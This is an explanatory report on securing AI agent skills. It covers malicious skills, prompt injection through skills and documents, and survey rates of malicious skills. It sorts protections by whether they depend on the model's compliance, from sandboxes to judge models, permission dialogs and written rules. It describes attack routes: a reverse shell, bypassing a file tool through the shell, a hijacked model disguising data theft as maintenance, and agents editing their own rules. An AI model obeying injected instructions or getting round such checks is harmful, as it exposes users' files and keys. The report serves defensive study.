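# Defence in depth for AI agent skills: which protections depend on the model's compliance, and where they leave gaps

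## Agent skills and the protections around them

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when doing a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing a code change. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, and that public marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills.

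Good skills make agents better at their work. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. But installing a skill also lets a stranger's text direct a program that can read files and run commands. Registries, software makers and security researchers have responded with scanners, permission prompts, sandboxes and written warnings to the model. A written warning works only if the model obeys it and a permission prompt works only if somebody reads it, whereas a sandbox works regardless of what the model does.

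### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. To make an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software called the harness, which loads skills, carries out the model's requests and applies permissions. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model writes a request to use one of these tools. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out, and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model works from. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to make failing tests pass. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for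 the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The agent can also use any command that the user could type at the terminal.

The model requests actions, and the harness executes them. A protection can therefore be placed in the text the model reads or in the software between a request and its execution.

### One skill, from author to execution

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presents the skill format through an example that helps an agent fill in PDF forms. Four files in the example's folder matter here: SKILL.md, which every skill must have; two more instruction files, reference.md and forms.md; and a Python script that extracts the fields from a form.

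Writing such a skill takes no programming unless the author wants a script. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires SKILL.md to start with a short header containing a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, but doesn't restrict the format of the instructions below it. The author doesn't have to declare which files or websites the skill will access. The optional allowed-tools field lists tools that may run without asking for permission, but the standard marks it as experimental. Claude Code's command line applies the field, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it.

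Publishing is about as easy. Some registries crawl public code repositories and list the skills they find. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, takes uploads. For a time, publishers needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to the *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a risk list from OWASP, a volunteer-run software security organisation.

A user installs the PDF skill by putting the folder where the harness looks for skills. Li and colleagues point out that this one approval covers every later session and whatever the skill may direct the agent to do, and that it still applies after the skill's contents change.

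The skill then loads in stages, a design its makers call progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). When the user asks for help with a form, the model compares the request with these descriptions to choose a skill. The choice depends on wording supplied by the skill's author, not on a list of verified publishers, so an author can write the description to get the skill selected more often.

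After selecting the PDF skill, the model requests the full SKILL.md, and the harness adds the text to the context. Because the task involves a form, the model also requests forms.md, while reference.md stays on the disk. Finally, the model requests that the harness run the Python script. Only the script's output enters the context, not its source code, so the model cannot see what else the script did.

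Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents a feature that lets an author embed a shell command in SKILL.md. Claude Code runs the command and pastes in the output before the model reads the skill, so the model cannot refuse to run it. The example in the documentation is a harmless command that lists recent changes to a project.

By default, all of this happens with the user's privileges, so a script can read the user's files and saved keys and send them over the network. The exceptions depend on the deployment. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional file and network isolation. For comparison, ChatGPT's 2023 plugins ran on the plugin provider's own servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and went through review before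 publication.

### Prompt injection and three threats

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the user's request, the skill's directions and the contents of a PDF all reach the model as text in one context. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and values through separate channels, so that a value could never become a command. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no equivalent separation.

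Researchers distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text, from indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through something the agent reads. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the indirect form. Skills make the problem harder than hostile web pages do. A model can at least in principle follow the rule "ignore instructions found in web pages", but a skill consists of instructions, and users install it so that the model will follow them.

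Three different threats follow from this.

A skill may be malicious from the start. Liu and colleagues describe one called math-calculator, whose script opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a live command line on the user's machine. However, of the 632 vulnerabilities they labelled in confirmed malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code.

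A good skill may also turn malicious after the user installs it, if an attacker takes over the author's account or tampers with a library the skill depends on. The original approval still applies because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text, so a review at installation doesn't catch later changes. Claude Code even picks up edits to SKILL.md during a running session, which is convenient for authors but shortens the time between tampering and effect.

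The remaining threat can arise even when the skill is harmless. For example, a harmless PDF skill opens a document in which someone has hidden instructions for the agent, and the model follows them. A scan of the skill's folder would not detect this attack, because the hostile text is in the document. Only a protection that operates while the agent is running can stop it.

Careless skill authors also add to the risk. If a skill downloads the latest version of a library, an attacker can change the skill's behaviour through that library without editing the skill itself.

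### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Two surveys from early 2026, both with Yi Liu as first author, report rates that differ by a factor of about 160, but the first is for vulnerable skills and the second is for skills confirmed as malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, near-empty and non-English skills, and skills whose repositories had disappeared, it analysed the remaining 31,132 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. The later survey, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, covered 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious.

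The two numbers measure different things. The first survey counted suspicious patterns in a skill's text or code as vulnerabilities. A scanner looked for patterns such as reading stored passwords, sending data to an outside address or hiding what the code does, and a language model then reviewed whatever the scanner had flagged. Liu and colleagues say this method cannot separate malice from negligence or merely risky habits. About half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency with no fixed version. Another 8.1% had patterns of ambiguous intent, and 5.2% had patterns the survey classed as likely malicious. Even this last group is mixed, and when the researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

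Their scanner found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills in a set of 200 that two researchers had labelled by hand, and 86.7% of its alarms were correct. Allowing for such errors, they estimate that 23% to 30% of skills are vulnerable, and they advise reading this as the share of skills that deserve review.

The later survey used a much stricter test, with three steps. First, a search for 14 patterns cut the 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%. The patterns no longer included unpinned dependencies, the most common finding in the first survey's categorised sample, which probably explains some of the drop from 26.1%. The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated container, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and monitored the skill's network traffic and file access. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 skills. Finally, two researchers reviewed each of these separately, and a skill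 counted as malicious only if both judged it so. Most of the skills they rejected were legitimate tools whose normal behaviour looks suspicious, such as password managers and penetration-testing software.

So 0.16% is a minimum, as Liu and colleagues say, and it is hard to tell how much higher the true share is. They re-examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. Applied to all the unconfirmed candidates, that rate would add roughly 80 skills and raise the malicious share to about 0.24%. They also found that 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. Nobody has established how many of those conceal an attack. If all of them did, the malicious share would be about 4%, still well short of 26%. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run in a container.

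Another count gives a similar rate. *MalSkills* (2026), which presents a detection tool, reports 620 flagged skills in a collection from seven registries. Reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, which is 0.27% of the collection if it holds the 150,000 skills that its name suggests.

Other published numbers are counts that cannot be converted into rates. *Technical Report* (2026) documents 76 hand-confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, but it counts republished copies separately and leaves many flagged skills unreviewed for lack of time. *MalSkillBench* (2026) uses 703 malicious skills from the same marketplace and attributes their narrow range to a few large campaigns. According to OWASP, one campaign, ClawHavoc, accounted for 1,184 skills from 12 publisher accounts. In the January survey of 98,380 skills, a single actor was behind 54.1% of the confirmed cases. Because so few people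 produce so much of the malware, any of these figures could double or halve when one group starts or stops.

A user's chance of encountering a malicious skill can also differ from the share of listed skills that are malicious, because downloads are very uneven. OWASP reports that five of the seven most-downloaded skills were malware at the peak of the ClawHub infection. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. For someone choosing from the most popular skills, the risk may be far higher than 0.16%.

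### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means placing several protections between a threat and a harm, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. The term comes from the military, where commanders prepare positions behind the front line so that the army still has defences if that line breaks, and the attack weakens as it advances. Nuclear engineers formalised the idea. In 1996 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, set out five levels, from preventing faults in the plant to protecting people after a release of radioactive material. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for combinations of firewalls, access controls, monitoring and backups.

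A familiar picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in organisations, presented in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move, and an accident gets through when holes in every slice line up. On this view, an imperfect protection can still be worth having, provided no shared cause makes its holes line up with the others'. OWASP takes a similar position on skills: "No single control is sufficient".

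### The layers in order

Each protection in such a system is a layer, and the layers between a given threat and a given harm form a stack. The simplest way to sort the layers around a skill is by when they act.

| Moment | Typical layers | Who or what applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Scans of submitted skills, checks on publishers' identities, cryptographic signatures | The registry |
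| Installation | Reading the skill through, lists of approved skills, a stored fingerprint of the files that exposes later changes | The user or the user's employer |
| Loading | Settings that keep a skill out of the context until a person calls it; written warnings about untrusted text | The harness; for warnings, the model |
| Action | Permission prompts, rules on which commands may run, a second model that reviews actions, a sandbox | The harness or the operating system, sometimes with a person |
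| Afterwards | Logs, restoring files, revoking keys, removing the skill from the registry | The user, security staff and the registry |

The protections in the first two rows apply to the skill as a package. They are suited to a skill that is malicious from the start, and they can catch a later change if someone repeats the check, but they can't catch a hostile document. Anthropic's advice to users is mostly of this kind: to install skills only from trusted sources, and to audit any others by reading the bundled files.

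Some protections apply when a skill is loaded, a stage that is easy to overlook. A Claude Code user can set a skill so that the model cannot load it unprompted, and the harness then keeps the skill out of the context until somebody types its name. A system prompt instruction to distrust outside text also applies at this stage, but it depends on the model following it.

Most of the protections act on the agent's individual requests. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each file edit or shell command. In its automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

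The layers in the last row limit damage that has already begun, but they don't cover all of it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so a user can restore the old version. According to Anthropic's documentation, this covers only files and cannot reverse actions on remote systems. That is a serious limit because data theft and exfiltration featured in 89.8% of the malicious skills that *MalSkills* confirmed. Registries took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported to them, but a takedown does not remove copies in other repositories or on the machines of people who had already installed the skills.

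## What it means for a protection to depend on the model's compliance

A protection depends on model compliance if it works only when the acting model follows a protective instruction. The acting model is the one that reads the skill and requests the actions, as opposed to any second model that checks them. A written warning depends on compliance, so it would fail if somebody hijacked the acting model, while a sandbox would still work. Sorting the layers around a skill by when they act doesn't show this difference.

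Most layers are less clear-cut than these two because software, people and the model share the work of starting a check, performing it and acting on the result. A layer depends on the acting model's compliance to the extent that the model does any of these things. Supplying the information a check relies on counts as performing part of it, so when a person approves an action based on the model's own description, the model has done part of the checking.

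| Layer | Who starts it | Who performs it | Who acts on the result | Roles left to the acting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system prompt warning about untrusted text | The model | The model | The model | Three |
| A file check that a skill tells the agent to run | The model | An ordinary program | The model | Two |
| An automatic test whose result goes to the model as advice | The harness | The test program | The model | One |
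| A permission prompt that shows the exact command | The harness | A person | The harness | None |
| A sandbox with no network access | The operating system | The operating system | The operating system | None |

The count in the last column matters when the model is unreliable rather than hostile. Suppose a model carries out each protective step 95% of the time, and lapses are independent. A layer that relies on the model for one step then works 95% of the time, and a layer that relies on it for all three works about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Once an attacker controls the model, the count no longer matters, because skipping one necessary step defeats the check.

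Acting on a check's result is the easiest of these roles to overlook, because a system full of automatic checks looks as if it enforces them. *EviACT* (2026), which presents an agent for repairing faulty programs, compares two versions of the same software checks, such as whether a proposed fix compiles, on the same 300 tasks. In one version, a failed check stopped the agent from moving on, while in the other the agent only received the result as feedback. The agent solved 81.0% of the tasks with the blocking checks and 72.7% with the advisory ones. Advisory checks did worse even though nobody was attacking the agent, but these figures measure repaired programs rather than prevented harms, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to security.

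Developers can often choose whether the model or ordinary software enforces a rule. A company can tell its agent in writing never to cancel a flight that has already flown, or it can make the booking system refuse such a request. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines the policies in three agent benchmarks and finds 93 requirements that ordinary software could enforce. Only 5 of them need elaborate techniques such as tracking data flows. Yet the benchmarks' own tools often leave the model to enforce even basic rules, including the one about flights.

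### The assume-compromise test

A quicker way to tell whether a layer depends on the model's compliance is to assume that the acting model follows the attacker's text, and ask whether the layer still works. The idea comes from an evaluation method that Fokou (2026) introduced in *Parallax*, an agent design that runs the model and the software that executes its requests as separate processes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) makes the same assumption to compare checks on agents' actions, and credits *Parallax* with naming it.

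Ordinary testing could not show whether the protections had any effect, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack even with all the protections switched off. (A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did go along with harmful requests in a brief manual trial.) Fokou therefore replaced the model with a program that sent 280 harmful tool requests directly to the software that approves actions, as a fully compromised model might. Without that software, all 280 went through. In its default configuration, the software blocked 277 (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

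The earlier runs had also included a configuration whose only protection was safety instructions in the prompt. Fokou could not repeat it here, because there was no longer a model to read the prompt, and concluded that such instructions give "zero protection" once an attacker controls the model. This conclusion follows from the set-up, not from a measurement. It also doesn't cover how often attackers gain control, which good instructions might reduce.

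The 98.9% figure deserves less weight than the method. Fokou tested a system he designed himself and added rules after early runs exposed gaps, so the figure probably overstates how well the system handles unfamiliar attacks.

Testing a single layer has to cover omissions as well as actions. A compromised model may request whatever the attacker wants, by any available route, and the layer should stop the request. The model may also never take a protective step, and the layer should still work without it. Fokou's injected requests cover only harmful actions. If a skill tells the model to verify a file and the model doesn't, the file goes unverified even though there is no harmful request to block.

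*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), an executive's account of the protections for a healthcare company's nine agents, describes four layers. Three don't depend on the model's compliance: an isolated container, a list of permitted network destinations, and a proxy that holds passwords and keys so that the agent never sees them. A hijacked agent could still send requests through the proxy, so this layer prevents the theft of keys more than their misuse. The fourth layer labels untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. Maiti calls it the most brittle of the four, but it was also the furthest along. According to Maiti's summary of the rollout, the written rules were already on all nine agents, in a file that the agents could edit, while the company was still moving to the architecture that included the other three layers.

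### Passing the test is not the same as covering the threat

A layer is enforced if software outside the acting model applies it regardless of what the model outputs. But a hijacked model may still be able to bypass it.

Operating system designers have a stricter standard for the reference monitor, the component that checks access to files and other resources. Programs must not be able to bypass or tamper with it, and its designers must be able to verify that it works. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply this standard to coding agents and conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of its criteria. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found access checks inside individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. The file tool's refusal did not depend on the model's compliance,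 but it blocked only one way of writing the file.

Li and colleagues call a protection "degraded" when it depends on the model's compliance or when another path bypasses it, but the two weaknesses need different repairs. Developers fix a dependence on compliance by removing the model's role in the protection, and they fix a bypass by moving the check to a point that every path passes through.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, more than the usual picture of an agent calling tools suggests. They include calls to remote tools, direct network connections and tasks handed to a scheduler. A gateway in front of the remote tools checks only the calls that pass through it. According to the paper's analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement it considers except a monitor in the operating system's kernel.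 One of these is a background process that keeps running after the request that started it has finished. The experiments tested only four of the 15 routes, so nobody has yet confirmed most of the analysis by measurement.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor on the host machine that checks every event entering or leaving the agent, whether or not the model complies. But whether an action is legitimate often depends on what the user intended and where the data came from, and a monitor on the host can only approximate either. If it can only allow or refuse actions, it will sometimes refuse legitimate work or let an attack through.

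### An English-assessment skill and its four protections

*The Skill Ceiling* (Phan, 2026) traces these dependencies through a single skill, which Phan wrote with the help of an AI model. The paper is self-published, and nobody tested the protections against an attack. It is useful as design reasoning but cannot show how well the protections work.

The skill, English Proficiency Scorecard, has Claude assess a person's English on six international frameworks and produce a document to show to employers or universities. Phan worried that somebody could edit the skill to slip political or otherwise biased content into a report that its readers would trust, or republish it under another name. Phan built four protections against such tampering.

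The simplest protection is a hash manifest, which lists a hash for each file in the package. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Anyone can check the files against the manifest with a standard command. The calculation is sound whatever the model does, but if nobody runs the check, a tampered package will run as readily as the original. An attacker who knows about the manifest can also change the files and update the hashes to match.

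Phan placed another check in the licence file so that a person wouldn't have to do it. SKILL.md tells the model to read the licence and confirm that its terms suit the user. Below the legal text, the licence contains the expected hash of SKILL.md and instructions to compute the actual hash and warn the user if the two differ. Phan expected a plagiarist to leave the licence alone because hardly anyone reads licences. The check works only if the model follows the instruction in SKILL.md and then those in the licence, and the model may skip either step. An editor who knows about the check can remove it, and Phan concedes that it relies on obscurity.

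Phan's third protection, Principle 7, is an instruction that requires neutral content. It tells Claude to ignore anything in the skill that seems to push toward bias, and to alert the user. The instruction can still work after someone has removed the hashes and the licence check. However, anyone able to insert biased text into SKILL.md can also delete Principle 7, which is in the same file. Phan estimates that removing the defences and republishing the skill would take minutes. If Principle 7 is still there, the model has to choose between two conflicting instructions in one document. Phan suggests a model might give more weight to a numbered principle than to a passing remark in the workflow, but acknowledges that this is untested.

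The header of SKILL.md names the author, and the manifest's hash covers the whole file, including that line. Changing the name therefore produces a mismatch as long as the original manifest is still there, but someone can still rebuild the package with a new name and manifest.

Phan's dependency map covers these four protections and three proposals that would need support from platforms or registries:

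| Protection | Needs model compliance? | Needs a user interface? | Threat addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash manifest | No, but someone must run the check | No | Changes to files |
| Check in the licence file | Yes | No, the model reports the result | Changes to files, social engineering |
| Principle 7 | Yes | Partly, the model must pass on a warning | Biased content added to the skill |
| Hashed author field | No | No | A false author's name in an existing package |
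| Digital signature (proposed) | No | No | A false author's name, forged hashes |
| Origin check against a registry (proposed) | No | No | A package that is not legitimate at all |
| Trust warnings (proposed) | No | Yes | Users not knowing that a skill is unverified |

Two of these entries seem to overstate how independent the protection is of the model's compliance, given who starts, performs and acts on each check. The manifest is independent only if a person or an outside program runs the comparison. If the user leaves it to the agent, the protection depends on the model to run the comparison and report the result accurately. Whether a manifest depends on compliance therefore varies by deployment, and nobody can tell from the file alone.

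The licence check's comparison needs no screen, but it only produces a warning to the user. In a headless deployment, where an agent runs with no person watching, nobody sees the warning. Phan acknowledges later in the paper that the manifest, the licence check and Principle 7 all need someone to receive the result and act on it.

Phan proposes that the platform compute the hashes before the model sees SKILL.md, and that it refuse unverified skills by default when nobody is watching. This takes all three roles away from the model. It also avoids the circularity that led Phan to reject having the skill contact a server to verify itself. A tampered skill could name the attacker's server, and the model could not tell that it was the wrong one.

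### The obedience paradox

The licence check relies on the model to run it, and Phan points out that the models most likely to do so are those that follow well-formatted instructions wherever they find them. A model with better judgement may notice that a licence file contains instructions, suspect a prompt injection and ignore them. Developers train models to be suspicious in this way, so progress against prompt injection could make the check less reliable. Phan therefore marks both the licence check and Principle 7 on the map as uncertain to survive such training.

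The obedient model isn't safe either. If an attacker adds a line telling it to skip the licence file, it may well follow that line too, because it has no good basis for preferring one instruction to the other. The check works best against a careless editor who doesn't know it exists and worst against someone who has read the skill closely.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, since Phan did not measure how often any model ran the check. The evidence for it is Phan's earlier study of about 350 runs, in which 12 of 17 model configurations followed harmful instructions embedded in documents. The study supports the claim that many models follow such instructions, but some conditions had only two runs each, so it can't give a precise estimate of how many.

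A developer testing a protective instruction might run a skill a hundred times on clean files and see the model perform the check every time. That result would measure the model's obedience, which an attacker would also exploit. A more informative test would add an instruction to skip the check and record which of the two instructions the model follows.

### Capability, alignment and determinism

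A model can try to comply and fail. If it tries to compute a SHA-256 hash without running a program, it will probably produce a plausible but incorrect string. Principle 7 is harder, since the model has to recognise bias that a tamperer may have disguised. Greater capability would help with both, but it doesn't determine whose instructions the model will follow. In Phan's earlier study, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 obeyed the harmful embedded instructions, while an older and faster Gemini model caught the manipulation in one document and missed it in another. The same model can also behave very differently depending on how an instruction arrives. Phan cites the SkillJect attack study, in which direct injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.0% of cases and injections through skills succeeded in 97.5%.

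Compliance is also distinct from alignment, the match between a model's aims and what its developers and users want. A well-aligned model may break a protective instruction because injected text has misled it about the user's wishes or because it mistakes the licence check for an attack, while a badly aligned model may obey every protective instruction for as long as doing so serves its aims. An outside check doesn't need to distinguish these cases. Fokou notes that such a check should treat a file deletion the same way whether the model has been hijacked, is pursuing the wrong goal or has misunderstood the request.

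Whether a protection depends on compliance is also separate from the distinction people tend to draw between probabilistic models and deterministic rules, which always give the same answer for the same input. Comparing two hashes is deterministic, but the protection still depends on compliance if the acting model decides whether to compare them. A second model that reviews every action may give different answers about the same action, but the review happens whether or not the acting model complies.

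A deterministic check can also be inaccurate. Yang tested 174 fixed rules that search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. On cases from cloud computing and related areas, which the rules did not target, they missed 46 of the 87 actions they should have blocked (52.9%). No attacker was trying to evade the rules, but one who knew them could do so by writing an action that matches none of them.

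### Hard cases

An agent asked to verify a file's hash will normally run a standard hashing program, whose output is reliable, but the model still decides whether to run it and what to tell the user. A hijacked model can report that the hashes match without having calculated anything. Someone who checks the harness's log might notice that the command is missing. If the harness compares the hashes instead, the check no longer depends on the model's compliance. The expected hash should also come from outside the package, or an attacker can replace it along with the file.

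The allowed-tools field in a skill's header removes permission prompts, although it looks like a restriction. Its effect doesn't depend on the model's compliance if the harness applies the list, but the list is just text if the harness ignores it. The bigger problem is that the skill's author chooses the entries. If the skill is malicious, that author is the attacker, and the list may give no protection even when the harness applies it perfectly. A limit on tools is more useful when the user or their employer sets it and the skill cannot widen it.

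A **judge model** is a second language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether it may proceed. If the harness sends every action to the judge and enforces the ruling, this protection doesn't depend on the acting model to start the check or obey the ruling. But the acting model still writes what the judge reads. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor in a deployed coding agent received text under the agent's control, which a hijacked model could use to get its own request approved.

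Fokou's design reduces that risk. The judge sees only the action's type and content, not the conversation, and is instructed to treat everything it reads as data. It must also repeat a secret string in its answer, or the software blocks the action. This check catches injections that completely disrupt the answer, but an attacker might still persuade the judge to approve the action and repeat the string. Withholding the conversation can also let attacks through. The three that got through Fokou's default configuration were all ambiguous actions that the judge approved without knowing their context.

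A judge model can work without the acting model's compliance, but it still depends on its own, and an attacker may be able to reach both models with the same text. If the acting model has to call the judge itself, as it would any other tool, the protection depends on the acting model's compliance too.

A judge may also refer an action to a person instead of deciding. In Yang's tests, one judge did this for 47 of 560 actions that should have been blocked. The judge missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. They should count as misses if no person is there to respond.

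An approval dialog depends on the model's compliance when the model writes the text in it. The harness opens the dialog and carries out the person's decision, but the person is judging the model's account of the action, such as "remove temporary files". A hijacked model can describe a theft as routine maintenance.

The dialog passes the assume-compromise test only if the harness builds the text from the request itself, showing the exact command, file or network address. Even then, the model may have used the earlier conversation to try to persuade the user to say yes. Fokou excludes such persuasion from the scope of *Parallax* because software cannot intervene between the model's words and the user's judgement. An exact command may also reveal little. If a skill has the agent run a Python script, the dialog can accurately show the script's name without showing what the script does.

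## Protections written as instructions to the model

The easiest protection to add to an agent is a sentence telling it what not to do. Developers put these instructions in system prompts, project files and skills. They also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, and train models to give some sources more weight than others. All of these methods depend on the acting model's compliance. In tests, they reduced successful attacks by anywhere from almost nothing to more than four-fifths, depending on the model and on how much the defender knew about the attack beforehand.

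### Rules in system prompts and project files

A system prompt is text that an agent's developer supplies with every call to the model. Users of a coding agent can add their own rules in a project file, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md.

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their instruction files as guidance. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, it says to use a hook, a program that the harness runs before a tool call. OpenAI's *Customization* says AGENTS.md "shapes behavior" and advises developers to pair it with tools that enforce the same rules. It names pre-commit hooks, linters and type checkers, which mostly check code and so wouldn't stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger.

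Anthropic recommends that companies use settings to block commands or file paths and to switch on the sandbox, and use CLAUDE.md for coding style and reminders about data handling. This split makes sense because software can block a command but often can't tell which of a company's documents are confidential. But leaking data is the most common aim of malicious skills, and the split puts some of the rules against it in CLAUDE.md, which nothing enforces.

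An administrator can install a company-wide CLAUDE.md that users cannot exclude. This guarantees that the model receives the text, but not that it complies. According to Anthropic, Claude follows short, specific rules more consistently, files longer than about 200 lines reduce adherence, and Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. Phan cites a 2026 analysis by Mason that produced 152 findings from the vendors' own system prompts for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, including contradictions that the models resolve without telling anyone.

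Some rules also load late or not at all. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md, or a rule tied to certain files, only when Claude reads a matching file. A rule tied to customer records would probably not load if a skill's script, rather than Claude, opened the records.

The agent may be able to edit its own rules too. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to update AGENTS.md after a correction so that later sessions keep the fix. But a hijacked agent with the same access could weaken the rules for every later session. The healthcare company that Maiti described had left its agents' written rules open to the same kind of editing.

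Settings also need testing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, recommends setting enforceable boundaries in the configuration file, but warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the user's computer regardless of the configuration.

### Safety text in skills, and skills for security

An author can write protective rules into SKILL.md, as Phan did with Principle 7 and the licence-file check. Whoever publishes or alters the skill controls these rules, and a malicious author will leave them out.

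A separate security skill avoids that problem. It contains only rules for recognising and refusing harmful actions, and the user or their employer chooses it. However, progressive disclosure applies to security skills too, so an installed skill's rules stay out of the context until the model or the user selects it. The model has little reason to select a security skill when asked to make some slides, because the request doesn't look like a security task.

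In Codex, a skill's description may not reach the model. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex shortens descriptions when a user has many skills. If the collection is very large, it may omit some skills from the initial list, in which case it warns the user.

If a security skill stops half of all attacks when it is loaded, but the model loads it in only a fifth of the sessions that need it, it stops 10% of attacks. An attacker can reduce that figure. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillShield* that a malicious first request could influence the model before it loads the policy, or persuade it not to load the policy at all.

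They therefore put the whole security skill in the system prompt before the session starts. This adds as many as 2,400 tokens to each model call, and they estimate that it takes up 2.4% to 12% of the context in a ten-step session. The skill format then only packages the rules, which work like any other system prompt rules. A Claude Code user can get much the same result by writing them in CLAUDE.md.

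### Marking outside text and training models to rank sources

When an agent opens a web page or a document, the harness can mark the text before the model reads it, for example by putting it between delimiters or encoding it. The system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in marked text. Spotlighting is a well-known version of this method. The harness can apply the marks reliably, but the protection still depends on the model following that instruction.

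*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model may not respect the delimiters between trusted and untrusted text. The delimiters are in the same context as everything else the model reads, so they mark a boundary but don't isolate the text inside it, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

Developers can also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's request, and both above text that its tools return. A related method, Meta SecAlign, trains a model not to follow instructions in the part of its input reserved for data. Nobody can remove this protection by editing a file, but companies that use a model through a provider's API usually can't retrain it, so they depend on the ranking the provider has taught it.

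Marking and ranking both assume that outside text is data and contains no instructions the model should follow. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill-Inject* that skills break this assumption, because they contain instructions the model is meant to follow. The model therefore can't treat the presence of an instruction in a skill as a sign of an attack, and has to judge whether any of the instructions are harmful.

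### The shared-form argument

Phan develops this difficulty into an argument about all defences that look for instructions in text. It has four steps:

1. A skill and an injection both reach the model as text that asks it to do something.
2. A defence that blocks text for containing instructions will block both, and a model that follows all such text will follow both.
3. Users need their skills to work, so blocking both is not acceptable.
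4. Something outside the text must therefore tell the two apart, such as a verified record of where each came from.

For the first step, Phan cites Zverev and colleagues (2024), who found no model that reliably separated instructions from data. Phan traces this to training. A model first learns to predict all kinds of text without distinguishing content to understand from instructions to follow, and further training then rewards it for acting on what it reads.

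Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks in which an agent has to act on what it finds, such as following a configuration file. Many defences that had looked effective on earlier benchmarks worked by suppressing outside text, and failed when the agent needed that text. Following a skill is this kind of task, although the benchmark was not designed around skills.

The second step covers only defences that judge text by its form. A model can also consider what an instruction would do, so it may need no outside signal to refuse a plainly harmful one. For example, it can follow a skill for making slides but refuse an instruction in it to delete the disk. In tests by Schmotz and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out only 8.5% of the plainly harmful instructions planted in skills.

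The argument that a model needs information from outside the skill's text is much stronger for instructions that look innocent. Suppose a skill tells the agent to copy every finished document to a backup server. This is good practice if the user's company runs the server and theft if an attacker does, but the instruction doesn't show who runs it. That information has to come from a source the skill's author doesn't control, such as a list of approved servers that the company puts in the system prompt.

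A skill's provenance alone may not show whether it is safe. Phan compares verification of skills to an HTTPS certificate, which shows that somebody has checked a website's identity but not that the website is trustworthy. Similarly, a company could know exactly who published a skill and still not know whether its backup server is safe.

### Can the model judge whom an instruction benefits?

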